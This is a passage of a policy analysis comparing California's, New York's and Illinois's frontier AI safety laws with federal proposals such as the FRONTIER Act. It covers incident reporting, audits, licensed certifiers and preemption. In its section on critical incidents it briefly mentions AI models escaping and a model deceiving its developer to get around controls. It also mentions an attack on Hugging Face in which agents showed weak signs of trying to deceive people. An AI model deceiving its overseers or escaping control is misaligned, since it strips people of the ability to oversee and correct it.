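New York's amended RAISE Act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of this but is stricter on a few points. Companies must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. California lets a company choose a different reasonable schedule for its internal-use summaries, but in New York officials must agree to it.

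The original RAISE Act went further by requiring safeguards against unreasonable risk, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the lighter version on 27 March 2026. New York assigned enforcement to its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

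Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but dropped it in later negotiations.

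| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California and Illinois laws protect employees who report dangers, but New York's amended act does not. Illinois also requires more elaborate internal reporting channels and bars its cities from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

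### What has California's law achieved so far?

California's law is the only one of the three in force, and little evidence about compliance is public. Reports of incidents and internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027. By the same date, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the compute and revenue thresholds.

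The best-known accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A state will find it hard to prove a violation if a company can argue that its own promise was unclear.

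The law's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. A model's escape or the theft of its parameters counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes a full catastrophe. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face probably didn't meet this definition. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and METR found only weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but a reporting law shouldn't depend on companies volunteering information. The FRONTIER Act would fix this by counting any loss of control as a critical incident, even if nobody is injured.

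### A plan, but is it a good one?

The most serious criticism of the three state laws is that they require a developer to have a plan but not an adequate one. For example, the developer of the model that finds software flaws could write a framework that requires extra safeguards only once a model can shut down a national power grid without help. If honest tests showed that the model could take over a hospital's network but not a power grid, the developer could release it without those safeguards and still follow its framework.

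An Illinois audit might not change the result. The auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. SaferAI's median score of 18% suggests that those standards are often poor, so a company could pass its audit with a weak framework. ARI therefore distinguishes compliance (whether a developer follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). ARI wants the federal government to set minimum standards and judge adequacy itself.

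The case for starting with disclosure is reasonable. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A bad test written into law could waste companies' effort for years. Brookings adds that much of SB 53 requires all major companies to follow practices they already claim to follow, which reduces the advantage a company would gain by being less careful. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, as SaferAI did.

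But disclosure has now produced enough evidence to set some minimum standards. A regulator could require every framework to state how much risk the company will accept and who can stop a release, without having to predict the future of AI.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to reduce catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Because this test compares total benefits with total risk, a developer could pass it without adopting a worthwhile safeguard. In the earlier example, a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe had an expected cost of $10 billion, and a $2 billion safeguard would have halved that cost. If the model's expected benefits were $20 billion, it would pass without the safeguard, even though spending the $2 billion would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. A better standard would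 also require developers to take every precaution worth more than it costs. Officials could add this to the bill's separate minimum requirements for frameworks, but they would not have to.

### Licensed private certifiers

Governments struggle to hire people who can judge a frontier developer's work, so some proposals give much of the job to private bodies. The government would license and supervise these bodies, which would examine the developers. Ball's version is voluntary and offers certified developers protection from some lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would make examination compulsory for the largest developers.

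The bill calls the examiners independent verification organisations. Each would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would get a developer to correct problems. Once licensed, it could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

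Private certifiers could pay more than the government does and try different methods, but developers might choose the most lenient one. Lorica gives the example of credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while collecting fees from the banks selling them. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail.

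A certifier of frontier AI may have only a handful of clients. If it had five that paid the same amount, it would lose a fifth of its income by offending one, and the other four would notice.

The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. A certifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives certifiers a good reason to put warnings in writing, though perhaps also to list every imaginable problem to avoid blame later. The threat of losing a licence works best after something has visibly gone wrong, so if catastrophes are rare, a lenient certifier could keep its licence and its clients for years.

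ARI's safeguards apply earlier. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the certifiers. Certifiers would have to rotate, and none could depend too heavily on one client. Eventually each developer would have two certifiers for each type of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned, and a large difference between their findings would prompt an investigation. ARI considers the present market too weak for this, so government examiners would do all the work at first and always keep a share of it. Starting with government examiners is safer, because a government that has never examined a developer itself can't easily tell whether a certifier has done it well.

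### What is before Congress?

The proposals for federal law differ mainly in whether officials or private bodies would judge the developers, and in how easily the government could stop a model.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Who would check or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026) | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties based on revenue and AI spending | Frameworks, audits, incident reports, and outside verification for the largest developers | Commerce Department, US attorney general, participating state attorneys general, licensed private bodies |
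| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Development of frontier models | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection | CAISI and private verification bodies |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, September 2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Take part in government testing before releasing a model | Energy Department |
| ARI's blueprint | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year spent on training | Meet federal safety standards, and report every quarter on the automation of AI research | Federal examiners, later helped by private ones |
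| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Frontier developers | Risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of development | Federal government, with states free to go further in most areas |

ARI notes that Google and OpenAI have also published blueprints for federal legislation.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the bills. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the sponsors of the June draft, introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). To count as a "large" developer, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A "very large" one would need $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because the spending test covers three years, it would reach companies spending a third as much a year as those in Ball and Ramakrishnan's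 example. But the revenue condition would exclude a company like Safe Superintelligence while it had nothing to sell.

Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would keep the law from covering ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The bill also addresses the improvised restrictions of June 2026. The secretary of commerce could stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in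 any other way.

These are real limits, but 45 days is a long time in this industry. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have kept the models off the market for just as long without a final finding. ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. An official might also get around the FRONTIER Act by citing a different reason, such as foreign access to the model.

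Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills this year. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

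Preemption has been one of the main obstacles to a federal law. Supporters of preemption argue that a frontier model is a national product, so the strictest large state effectively makes the rules for everyone. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complain that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on the rest of the country. The three states with frontier laws make up about 40% of the American AI market, by lawmakers' estimate (Dougherty 2026), and people in the other 47 states didn't elect the legislators who wrote those laws.

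State laws can also differ even when they look alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states might count training compute differently, for example by including or excluding failed runs, so one state's law might cover a model that another's doesn't. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cites preventing a patchwork of state laws as a reason for the bill.

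So far, the three frontier laws share most of their definitions and thresholds, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours will meet both California's deadline and New York's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as "essentially a national framework". The complaint about a patchwork is stronger against laws on uses such as hiring, which vary much more.

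Opponents of preemption also point out that the states acted while Congress didn't. If Congress blocks state laws and then passes a weak federal law, or none, the states can't fill the gap. States can also try out ideas, as Illinois is doing with audits.

The effect of a federal law depends heavily on which state rules it replaces. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors name all three state laws as targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. The bill's summary doesn't list whistleblower protection among the subjects it would take away from states, so they could presumably keep their whistleblower rules.

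The federal duties would be stricter in some ways. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, while the FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $1 million a day. But a developer with $600 million in revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework under California's law and not under the federal one. Federal frameworks wouldn't be due until at least a year after the bill became law, so if preemption began immediately, developers would have no legal duty to keep a framework in the meantime.

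LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. ARI would let a developer satisfy a state rule by complying with a federal one that covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. SB 53 already allows something similar for incident reports, if California officials approve the federal standard.

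ARI's approach would remove most duplicated paperwork without letting a weak federal rule cancel a stronger state one. It wouldn't satisfy people who want a single national limit on what developers must do, because states could still demand more. Congress could reasonably give developers that limit in exchange for federal standards of adequacy and enough staff to enforce them, as long as state duties stayed in force until the federal ones took effect.
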